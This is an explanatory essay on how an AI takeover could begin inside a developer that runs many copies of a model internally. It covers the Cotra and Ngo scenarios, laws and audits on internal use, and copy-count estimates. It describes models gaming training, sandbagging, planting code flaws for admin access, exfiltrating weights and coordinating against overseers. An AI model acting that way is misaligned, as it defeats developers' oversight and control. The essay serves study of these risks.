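# AI takeover beginning from mass internal deployment at an AI developer

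## What internal deployment is and the argument in outline

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. In one of several ways that writers on AI risk have described it might happen, the takeover starts inside a company that develops AI, before the public has access to the system. The company builds a model roughly as able as a skilled professional, runs a great many copies of it to speed up its own research, and loses control of them. The argument relies on fairly ordinary facts about how companies build and run AI models.

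### Models, weights, copies and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. An algorithm sets them during training, rather than a programmer, by repeatedly measuring how far the model's output falls short and adjusting the weights to improve it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer prepares the model for use, partly by showing it examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the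 model attempts tasks and is rewarded for outputs that score well. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns the reward, including behaviour the developer never meant to encourage.

Compute means chips and the computing time they provide. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but once it is trained, anyone with enough compute and the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, can run many copies of it at once. The copies have the same skills and largely the same dispositions, though each works on its own task and sees only its own material. A company needs only spare chips to add another copy, whereas it has to find or train another human expert.

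On its own, a model only turns an input into an output. Developers make it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer it can operate, and adding software that lets it plan and act over many steps. The AI systems that do research in the takeover argument are agents of this kind.

### Internal deployment

The first user of an AI system is normally the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as "making an AI system available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly broader definition, which also includes a publicly released model if the company's own staff use a version with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker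 safety filters. The broader definition suits the takeover argument better, because releasing a model to the public does not end the special position of the copies used inside the company.

Part of the delay before release is testing. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months before launching it. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. It then gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Delaney and colleagues think the delay had shortened before Mythos Preview. They cite the three weeks of outside testing that preceded GPT-5, but acknowledge that this is weak evidence because OpenAI may have had the model for longer.

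Commercial motives could lengthen the head start further. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest labour at an AI company, so a model able to do their job may be worth more used internally than sold. A company might also withhold its best model to keep competitors from using it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites company leaders' statements about using AI to develop AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has set the goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". However, Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview for fear of misuse, so that case is weak evidence that companies will withhold their best models for competitive reasons.

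How much an internal system matters depends on what the company lets it do. Stix and colleagues distinguish three grades of use, in rising order of autonomy:

- Light professional use: an employee puts questions to the model or gets its help with a problem in the day's work.
- Work support: staff hand over a portion of a project, and a person or another AI system decides the next step from the output.
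- Virtual worker: the system makes its own decisions on a self-contained project, on work that would take experts many hours, or on very large parts of the organisation's business, up to the point of replacing whole teams.

The takeover argument concerns virtual workers that do what *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls "privileged tasks". These are tasks that materially shape a developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models, doing safety research and maintaining the core systems. A virtual worker that generates the next model's training data has far more influence over that model than one that drafts marketing copy. Anthropic has already moved some way towards giving AI systems this kind of work. By its own measurements, the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only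 high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

Outsiders can check very little about internal deployment. Independent researchers and millions of users test a model after it launches as a product, but they can't test one that stays inside the company. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with every request because they haven't been trained to refuse. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plans companies must describe.

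### Misalignment and scheming

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues describe two main ways this could happen. The developer may reward the wrong thing. For example, a coding model that earns its reward whenever the tests pass can learn to tamper with the tests. Or the model may behave well throughout training and badly afterwards, because in training, but not later, pleasing its human raters meant doing what they really wanted. Instrumental convergence is the further hypothesis that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. A system with almost any long project will get further if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so it may gather compute and resist shutdown without malice or a built-in desire for power. This is a claim about capable planners in general, and how well it fits the models that companies actually train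 is an open question.

Scheming is when an AI covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals while appearing cooperative. A model that openly ignores an instruction may be misaligned, but it is not scheming. A scheming model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, or insert faults into safety research, while otherwise doing excellent work to earn trust. According to Stix and colleagues, researchers had already seen incompetent forms of scheming in controlled settings by 2025. A competent schemer would pass many of the checks meant to detect it, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. This also makes it hard to refute the hypothesis that a model is scheming, which sceptics can fairly object to.

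Stix and colleagues also give a hypothetical example of how a model could gradually learn to scheme while deployed. A company gives it the broad mission of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, and the company responds by giving it larger pieces of work and more freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal questions, and staff who try to change its objective. Each time the model quietly gets round a rule and the research speeds up, the success reinforces that behaviour, until evading oversight and collecting resources become habits. The example works only if the company keeps training the model, or trains later models, on the results of its real work.

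### The argument in six premises

Different writers assemble the argument differently, but its common core comes to this:

1. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do, appears first inside one developer.
2. The developer runs very many copies of it on AI research.
3. The copies get access to the developer's compute, its code and the training of later models.
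4. Human understanding of the work falls behind.
5. If the copies are misaligned and act together, they can take control of the developer and keep it.
6. From control of the developer, they can go on to control of the world.

The argument can rest on the number of AI systems, without assuming that they start out vastly smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that systems no more able than skilled humans could outnumber humanity's defenders and command more resources. Karnofsky put the first population at several hundred million copies, while Chan and colleagues more cautiously suggest the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Karnofsky expected such systems to spread through the economy before any takeover. He thought a world that created few AIs could be in many ways more dangerous, because one AI could then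 copy itself with little competition for servers.

The early premises have the most evidence. Developers have their models before anyone else does, and they use them for AI research. Chan and colleagues argue that companies may automate this work before most other work because it is almost entirely digital, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. The job also requires some access, since a researcher who cannot run experiments or change code is not much use. The company decides how much access to give and under what controls. The assumption of "one developer" in premise 1 is less certain, because several companies are pursuing the same goal. If two of them reached human-level AI in the same month, the copies inside each company would still be in much the same position relative to its staff, but they would have less time ahead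 of other developers' AI.

Chan and colleagues expect staff who do less of the research to lose both the chances to spot faults and the expertise to recognise them. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, makes a related point in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He imagines a process in which the AI does all the work and people only approve each step. They might keep approving steps they no longer understood because the AI argued that the process was safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail, who may find it hard to overrule software that has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Unlike the judge, people approving the design of an AI more capable than its designers would have no past experience of such decisions. Other AI systems could do the checking, but Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

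### Where the dispute lies

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Several of the six premises depend on fast progress, though none states this. If AI does AI research only moderately faster than people do, competitors stay close, staff have time to study what the copies produce, and governments have time to react. Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the research: improvements may get harder to find, experiments need compute and training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time whoever does them. They judge the evidence mixed and in places indirect, though consistent with a drastic acceleration. Conitzer accepts that the process might stall after producing somewhat better AI. He adds that people who work on the question disagree about what success would look like. When he joined a working group in October 2026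 on the conditions for letting AI improve itself, the proposals ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

Whether the copies would act together is at least as contested. Karnofsky's essay assumes coordination rather than arguing for it. It asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans kept building AI systems that coordinated against them, and then asks who would win. Shared weights make a common purpose easier to imagine, but copies with the same dispositions may still have different plans, distrust one another, or be unable to communicate unseen. In at least one case, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated with one another, but they did so on a test, which is very different from coordinating to control a company.

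Other objections concern the step from taking over a company to taking over the world. Conitzer quotes a post by Anthropic arguing that AI able to improve itself would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves, because elections and drug trials would still run on their own timetables. Chan and colleagues similarly allow that physical experiments and supply chains could slow change, and add that the spread of capable AI to other actors could preserve some balance of power. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power helps only if the other actors' AIs are on the humans' side. If AI systems in general have goals at odds with ours and cooperate, he argues, the outcome depends on their total strength relative to that of humans. His argument again relies on coordination, this time between AIs from different developers, which is harder to defend than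 coordination among copies of one model.

The argument is conditional on misalignment (the "if" in premise 5) and does not prove that it will occur. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) applies to a system that a company has deployed for AI research, that is highly capable, and that is misaligned and inclined to scheme. On the last condition, Apollo claims only that a developer could plausibly deploy such a system without knowing it. Someone who expects developers to solve alignment in time can accept every other premise and still reject the conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. That judgement rested on evidence published before December 2025 and did not address what goals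 a more capable successor would have.

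## How internal deployment became a focus of takeover analysis

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described the published safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as centred on testing a model before the public could use it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had done a good deal of such testing itself. By then, some writers on AI takeover had begun to place the danger earlier than in an older story, where the model does little harm until it leaves the lab.

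### Magma and Alex

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who then worked for Holden Karnofsky, published the story in July 2022 in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that a takeover was more likely than not if three assumptions all held:

- Racing forward: AI companies keep training the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat humanity if they were so inclined.
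- Human feedback scales far: a training recipe that Cotra calls "human feedback on diverse tasks" keeps working on larger models and harder tasks, until the models can do scientific research on their own.
- Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra thought human feedback might well scale that far. She adopted the other two assumptions without believing them, to explore what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover.

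Her fictional company, Magma, wants an artificial scientist that can do whatever a human scientist does at a desk. Its model, Alex, receives an image of a computer screen and outputs keystrokes. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate what a person would do at the keyboard. It then uses reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from maths puzzles and games to writing software and giving business advice. Human evaluators judge much of this work, though they sometimes defer to an automatic score.

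Throughout this lab phase, Alex stays on Magma's servers. It sees downloaded parts of the internet but isn't connected to it, and engineers can easily shut it down or restore an earlier version. Magma also trains Alex for safety. When researchers catch Alex deceiving someone, they create more situations like that one, penalise the deception and test again. Eventually they find no bad behaviour in any of their tests.

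Cotra mainly argues that this process rewards looking safe. A model that can do AI research will understand that it is a model in training. It will also understand its evaluators at least as well as a student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades. Evaluators are sometimes wrong, and in those cases an honest answer scores lower than the one they expect. She suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun. The highest-scoring strategy overall is to please the evaluators and deceive them wherever that raises the score, which she calls "playing the training game". More careful evaluators and trick tests would change how Alex played, but Alex would have no reason to stop unless Magma removed every case in which deception raised its score.

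In the lab this does limited damage. Cotra compares it to what students, advertisers and politicians do all the time.

Magma then deploys Alex, connecting hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to the internet and setting them to profitable research on things like computer chips, robots and AI training software. Their work expands the AI workforce, since better chips let Magma run more copies on the same budget, profits buy more chips, and AI research makes each copy cheaper to run or more capable. Before long Magma's data centre contains what Cotra calls a "virtual civilization", more advanced than the human one. Staff observing it are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex for crude outcomes such as rising profits.

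At this point the strategy Alex learned in the lab starts to favour a takeover. Suppose Alex wants reward. It can't always get the maximum while people control its training, because training that always gave the maximum would teach it nothing. It could get the maximum by seizing the machines that record its reward, and the attempt becomes more likely to succeed as the copies grow stronger. If Alex wants something else, it has much the same reason to take over, since people can retrain it away from whatever it wants. Catching a failed attempt may not help Magma much, because the obvious response is to penalise the attempt, and that could teach Alex to wait until it can win.

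Some people Cotra spoke to thought training would favour honest models because honesty is a simpler or more natural strategy. She was unconvinced, and thought it risky to rely on training being powerful enough to produce a world-changing model yet too weak to find a dishonest strategy that scores better. That is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't establish that training will find such a strategy. She also considered a version of Alex, her hypothetical model, that truly wants to help people. It too would have had to play the training game, so it would behave the same way in the lab as a model with quite different goals. Cotra conceded that a long run of passed safety tests would therefore not show which goals a model had.

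She wrote that the story was "not my mainline picture" of how such AI would arrive. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and no clear line between deploying one model and training the next. In that slower case, the most advanced systems would have learned mainly from years of their predecessors' real-world work. She thought the Magma version was more likely the sooner the technology arrived, and put the chance of the technology arriving within ten years at more than 5%. She believed the argument would mostly apply to the slower case too.

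Cotra uses "deployment" to mean the moment when Alex begins to act on the world outside the lab, whoever is using it. Much of what the copies do would count as internal deployment as Stix and colleagues define it, because they run in Magma's data centre and do Magma's research. But they also use the internet to send out chip designs, financial transactions and orders for synthetic DNA. The earlier lab phase consists only of training and testing. Cotra therefore leaves out a stage that matters a great deal to later writers, in which the company uses its finished model on its own systems but does not yet let it act outside them. The copies in Karnofsky's essay of the same year are also already at work in the wider economy.

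### The danger moves inside the company

Richard Ngo's *Twitter thread on AI takeover scenarios* (2024) is about that missing stage, which he calls "internal deployment". Ngo, an AI safety researcher, imagines a world that already uses human-level AI for many tasks. One company then trains a model that beats the best humans at almost everything done on a computer. If competition is as intense as it was in 2024, he expects the company's researchers to have the model writing code soon after training ends.

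Ngo assumes the model is as skilled as the best human hackers and writes code dozens of times faster than people do. It adds tens of thousands of lines a day to the company's own software, and a person would struggle to find one subtle, deliberate flaw among them. The model's job already gives it some permissions, and Ngo worries that it would use such flaws to gain more, up to administrator access to the company's servers. With that access, it could corrupt the next model's training data to change that model's values, copy its own weights to servers in another country, or tamper with the AI that customers use, for instance by adding a hidden instruction.

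Like Alex, Ngo's model behaves well during testing because it can't affect the world until the test is over. It differs from Alex in waiting only until the company first uses it. In his account, public release matters mainly because the model can also tamper with products already on sale.

Ngo acknowledged that he had only thin evidence that a model might behave this way. He pointed to Sydney, a hidden persona that users drew out of the Bing chatbot, which talked about valuing freedom and threatened people. He also cited Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that realised it was being tested without being told. These cases show that models can behave in ways their developers did not plan and can sometimes recognise a test, but neither model planted a flaw in its developer's code. Ngo wrote that "nobody really knows" when such behaviour might arise in more capable systems.

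He was more specific about the weakness of having other AI systems review the code as a defence. Inputs designed to make one model misbehave often work on unrelated models too, so the reviewer could fail on the same inputs as the model that wrote the code, even if the two weren't colluding.

By late 2024, *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* had reused the name Magma for its own fictional company. Its author describes the post as very rough initial thoughts. In the scenario, MAGMA has a model that can run AI experiments by itself, and uses it heavily inside the company, including for alignment research. The danger is that the model sabotages that research.

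In its January 2025 post, METR turned the concern into an argument about policy. Testing a product before sale makes sense for cars and toys, because the main risk falls on whoever buys them. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, while its developer is only storing it or using it internally. METR described three such risks:

- Someone steals the model's weights, or the methods needed to build a similar model, and uses them to do harm.
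- Employees of the company misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage AI research, copy its weights off the company's hardware, or gather human supporters by persuasion or coercion. This could begin during training.

A test shortly before release comes too late to stop employees or the model itself from doing damage in the preceding months, and it does little to prevent theft at any time. METR noted in a footnote that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can end the risk from deployment by withdrawing a product or stopping internal use, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them. The post compares this to work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before anyone deploys the result.

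Only one of the risks METR described concerns AI takeover, so even someone who doubts that models will ever scheme has reason to care about what a company does before it releases a model. METR's case rested on what could happen, and it gave no example of a model doing serious harm inside the company that developed it.

METR called testing before release probably necessary but insufficient. It wanted companies to also test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. Earlier testing would give more warning of dangerous capabilities, but a model skilled at scheming could pass an early test as easily as a late one. METR also recommended better monitoring of models used internally, disclosure of unreleased models' dangerous capabilities, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

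Three months later, in April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research published a report on what governing internal deployment might involve. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario set largely inside one AI company, came out the same month. Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", but acknowledged that there was no public evidence of how much scrutiny companies gave their internal systems. They worried about a scheming AI working unchecked on AI research, and also about a company whose research accelerated without outsiders noticing until the company had enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

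Their proposals went further than METR's. Companies would test for scheming before they first used a model internally, decide which staff could use it and for what, and create a board and a technical team to supervise its use. Before internal use began, they would also give selected staff and government agencies a system card, the document that normally describes a model's abilities and test results at launch. These proposals were based on the regulation of dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides.

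Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to mean more than public release, and a few definitions explicitly included internal use. Existing law may therefore have already reached further than people assumed.

### What laws and company policies require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, defines "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and deals with internal use separately. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it.

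The statute requires the framework to explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from both insiders and outsiders. The framework's account of catastrophic risk from internal use must include the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a possibility that Cotra, Ngo and METR had already written about. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, one of which is a model evading its developer's control.

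The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. It must also report certain incidents, and the state's reporting system records whether they involved internal use. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

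These duties give the state some information about internal deployment but give the public very little. The summaries are confidential, and the company must publish a report on a model, with the results of its risk assessments, only when it releases that model. It could therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing such a report. The law also does not define "extensively".

New York first passed something stricter. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, the original RAISE Act of December 2025 required a yearly independent audit. It also banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that the governor signed in March 2026 drops both. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's on internal use, with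 some differences in how the state enforces it:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who can replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer | The developer, with the regulator's agreement |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
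| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI companies | Yes | No |

The regulator's say over the schedule is a small difference but perhaps a useful one, since AI research inside a company could change a great deal between reports. New York also forbids a large company to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. This requirement applies even before the model is released, but the statement covers matters such as owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. In late 2026, only California's law is in force. In March, the White House was pressing Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect both states' laws.

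The European Union's rules depend more on release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that companies can choose to sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must carry out the code's risk-management process whenever they make major deployment decisions, such as releasing a model on the EU market or significantly updating it. The law firm BCLP says they also send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before it goes on the market. A model that never left its developer would reach none of these points. But CSET gives release and significant updates only as examples, and the code also requires signatories to keep their models secure, which presumably includes unreleased ones.

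Company policy has changed partly under legal pressure. In California, a large developer can no longer publish a framework that requires review only of the decision to release a model, and it can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily went further for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company's internal use as a whole and designed the assessment so that it could be repeated at intervals, regardless of what the companies were releasing. It concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment",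 meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

METR acknowledged how much the project depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact private information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It has tentatively planned another round for late 2026. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra was one of the two researchers who led the project.

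## How many copies one developer could run, and whether they would act together

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies come out of a single division. In his Cold Takes essay he assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.) Dividing the training compute by the running cost gives the time for which that compute could keep one copy going:

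10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

That is about 300 million years. A developer that had just finished training could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each with the same amount of compute it had used for training. Karnofsky compared this number with the US armed forces and the world's working-age population. It would be more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the working-age population.

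Karnofsky took both inputs from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute human-level AI will need, partly from the computing power of the brain. He chose values that fit human-level AI arriving early, around 2036, and noted that Cotra's central estimates would make his case stronger, though for a later date.

### The same sum with a smaller training run

Developers have so far trained their models with far less compute than that. By September 2025, the largest training run in the published estimates of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Karnofsky's figure for the compute one copy uses per second, that is enough to run one copy for 5 × 10¹² seconds, or about 160,000 copy-years, a copy-year being one copy running for one year. The population is 2,000 times smaller because the training run used 2,000 times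 less compute.

Training runs are growing, so the figure could soon be out of date. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, projected that the leading developer would finish a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027. On the other hand, Karnofsky's running cost was only a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure cuts every answer tenfold:

| Training compute | Copy-years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Copy-years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
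|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP (Karnofsky's assumption) | 300 million | 30 million |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (Dean's projection for early 2027) | 6 million | 600,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest estimate by September 2025) | 160,000 | 16,000 |

A population of 160,000 copies would be an enormous research staff, though too small to defeat humanity by numbers alone. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, put the combined workforce of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, and not all of those employees do research. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes current progress to between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers. A copy running nonstop all year would also work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee.

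The smaller number therefore does little to weaken the premise that a developer could run very many copies on AI research, but it casts more doubt on the later step from taking over the company to taking over the world. A few hundred thousand copies would need some advantage over the rest of humanity besides headcount, such as their position inside the company or the ability to increase their own numbers through research.

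### What the number depends on

A single training run takes up only a small part of a large developer's compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which on paper is enough for ten copies at Karnofsky's estimate of the compute each copy needs. Chips running a language model achieve much less, perhaps 5% to 30% of that rate on the assumptions of Denain and colleagues. OpenAI's whole fleet could then have run between about 900,000 and 5 million copies at once. The fleet had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. If that continued and each copy still needed the same compute, the number of copies it could run would also quadruple every year.

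No developer could use all its chips to run AI researchers, because it also needs them to train new models, test ideas and serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers. Dean expected the leading developer of 2027 to use about 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, and 35% for research experiments by the end of the year. He reasoned that beyond a certain point, extra researchers would have no chips left to test their ideas on. Six per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have supported roughly 50,000 to 300,000 copies, using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs.

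Dean describes his compute shares as a best guess, and a company could change them quickly. If OpenAI had moved the half of its compute that served customers to running AI researchers, it could have run about eight times as many as on Dean's 6%. The company would also run other copies internally to generate training data, to which Dean allotted another 22% of compute.

The computing power needed to run a human-level AI is harder to estimate, because nobody has run one yet. Denain and colleagues approached the question by counting tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. They estimated from OpenAI's chips and figures on ChatGPT use that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5 was producing as many tokens as 80 million people. But it seems to need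 more tokens than a person to do the same work. On programming tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, compared with about 30,000 for the person. Adjusting for this difference gives the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Their combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, so Karnofsky's figure is just about inside it. When they instead divided OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the brain's computing power, they got only about 100,000. These "digital workers" could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and the first human-level AI might take much more computing power to run. If it had to write out far more reasoning on each problem to match skilled people, the developer could run correspondingly fewer copies at first.

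A developer can also run fewer copies at higher speed. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and it can use a single reading for hundreds of copies at once. Running more copies together produces more tokens in total, but each copy runs more slowly because the chip must also load the other copies' working data. Dean calculated this tradeoff for 1,000 of the specialised chips he expected developers to have in 2027. They could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, about five times the speed of human thought, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, about 160 times the speed of human thought. Together, the faster copies would produce about a fifteenth as many tokens per second.

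He guessed that the developer would settle in between, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. His summary gives about a million copies for the later date. These speeds measure thinking rather than finished work. At 230 tokens a second, a model that used as many tokens as GPT-5 would need between 7 and 72 minutes for a programming task that takes a person an hour.

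Some people who have worked at AI companies expect larger populations. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the resources used to train what he calls "powerful AI" could run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the chip clusters that companies were projected to have by about 2027. Even a million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, if thinking faster means finishing work proportionally faster. Amodei was also describing a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which is well beyond the human-level AI that the takeover argument requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

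The closest thing to a measured figure comes from Amodei's company, Anthropic. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is three times Denain and colleagues' estimate of the number of people employed by all the frontier companies, and it excludes any agents on other platforms. But Anthropic also said that Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area of research and development that it measured. Many of the agents were presumably doing pieces of a project that a person had planned, so 30,000 of them would get much less done than 30,000 skilled researchers.

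### Finding work for the copies

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a self-described non-specialist reply to Karnofsky's essay, objects that a large workforce is hard to organise. If a manager at a commodity trading firm suddenly received a million new staff, most of them would be no use until the manager had written job descriptions and built a hierarchy. A million drones watching over a city might be fairly easy to manage, but even a thousand office workers have to do things in the right order and keep out of one another's way.

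Much of the reply comes from the same post. Scientific research may divide into separate pieces that need little central management. A company would probably have years of practice with weaker AI systems, and it could put more capable AIs in charge of the rest. The post concludes that Karnofsky's takeover argument is plausible and doesn't depend heavily on hundreds of millions of copies, which fits well with the smaller figures.

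There is some direct evidence that agents can organise research among themselves. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, nine agents worked on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and posting their findings to a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the target performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. However, nine agents are easier to organise than 30,000, and these agents could measure their progress with a score, which much research lacks.

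Extra labour also seems to bring less than proportional gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double the overall rate of AI progress. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the change to AI. On this evidence, the objection is right that a company's output wouldn't grow in proportion to its number of agents, but wrong if it means that the agents would mostly be idle.

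Solving the management problem creates a safety risk. A company that wants thousands of copies to work on one project has to let them exchange messages, divide up the work and take instructions from one another. The same arrangements would help misaligned copies act together against the company.

### When copies would act as one

Karnofsky's only suggestion for how the AIs in his scenario might coordinate was that they could open email accounts and write to one another. Communication would help little if the copies had different goals, so the more basic question is whether copies of one model would have a common purpose.

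*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* discusses the view of AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that the first highly capable AIs will probably be either all aligned or all misaligned. He expects them to coordinate easily to the extent that they are near-copies. A copy can try to predict what another would do by considering what it would do itself in the same position. Training copies to work in teams should improve these predictions. If they could also make promises that other copies had good reason to believe, they might avoid the distrust that often divides human conspirators.

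But identical weights do not guarantee a common goal. If training leaves every copy wanting the highest possible score on its own task, two copies have the same disposition but compete for the same chips. If both instead want the world to be a certain way, neither has any reason to care which of them brings it about. The post cites the researcher Kaj Sotala for the view that a fleet of AIs would need specific design features, such as shared goals and no self-interest, to reach its full potential as a unified group. That is a reason not to assume that copies will act together just because they share weights, but a developer might well build in those features to get better teamwork.

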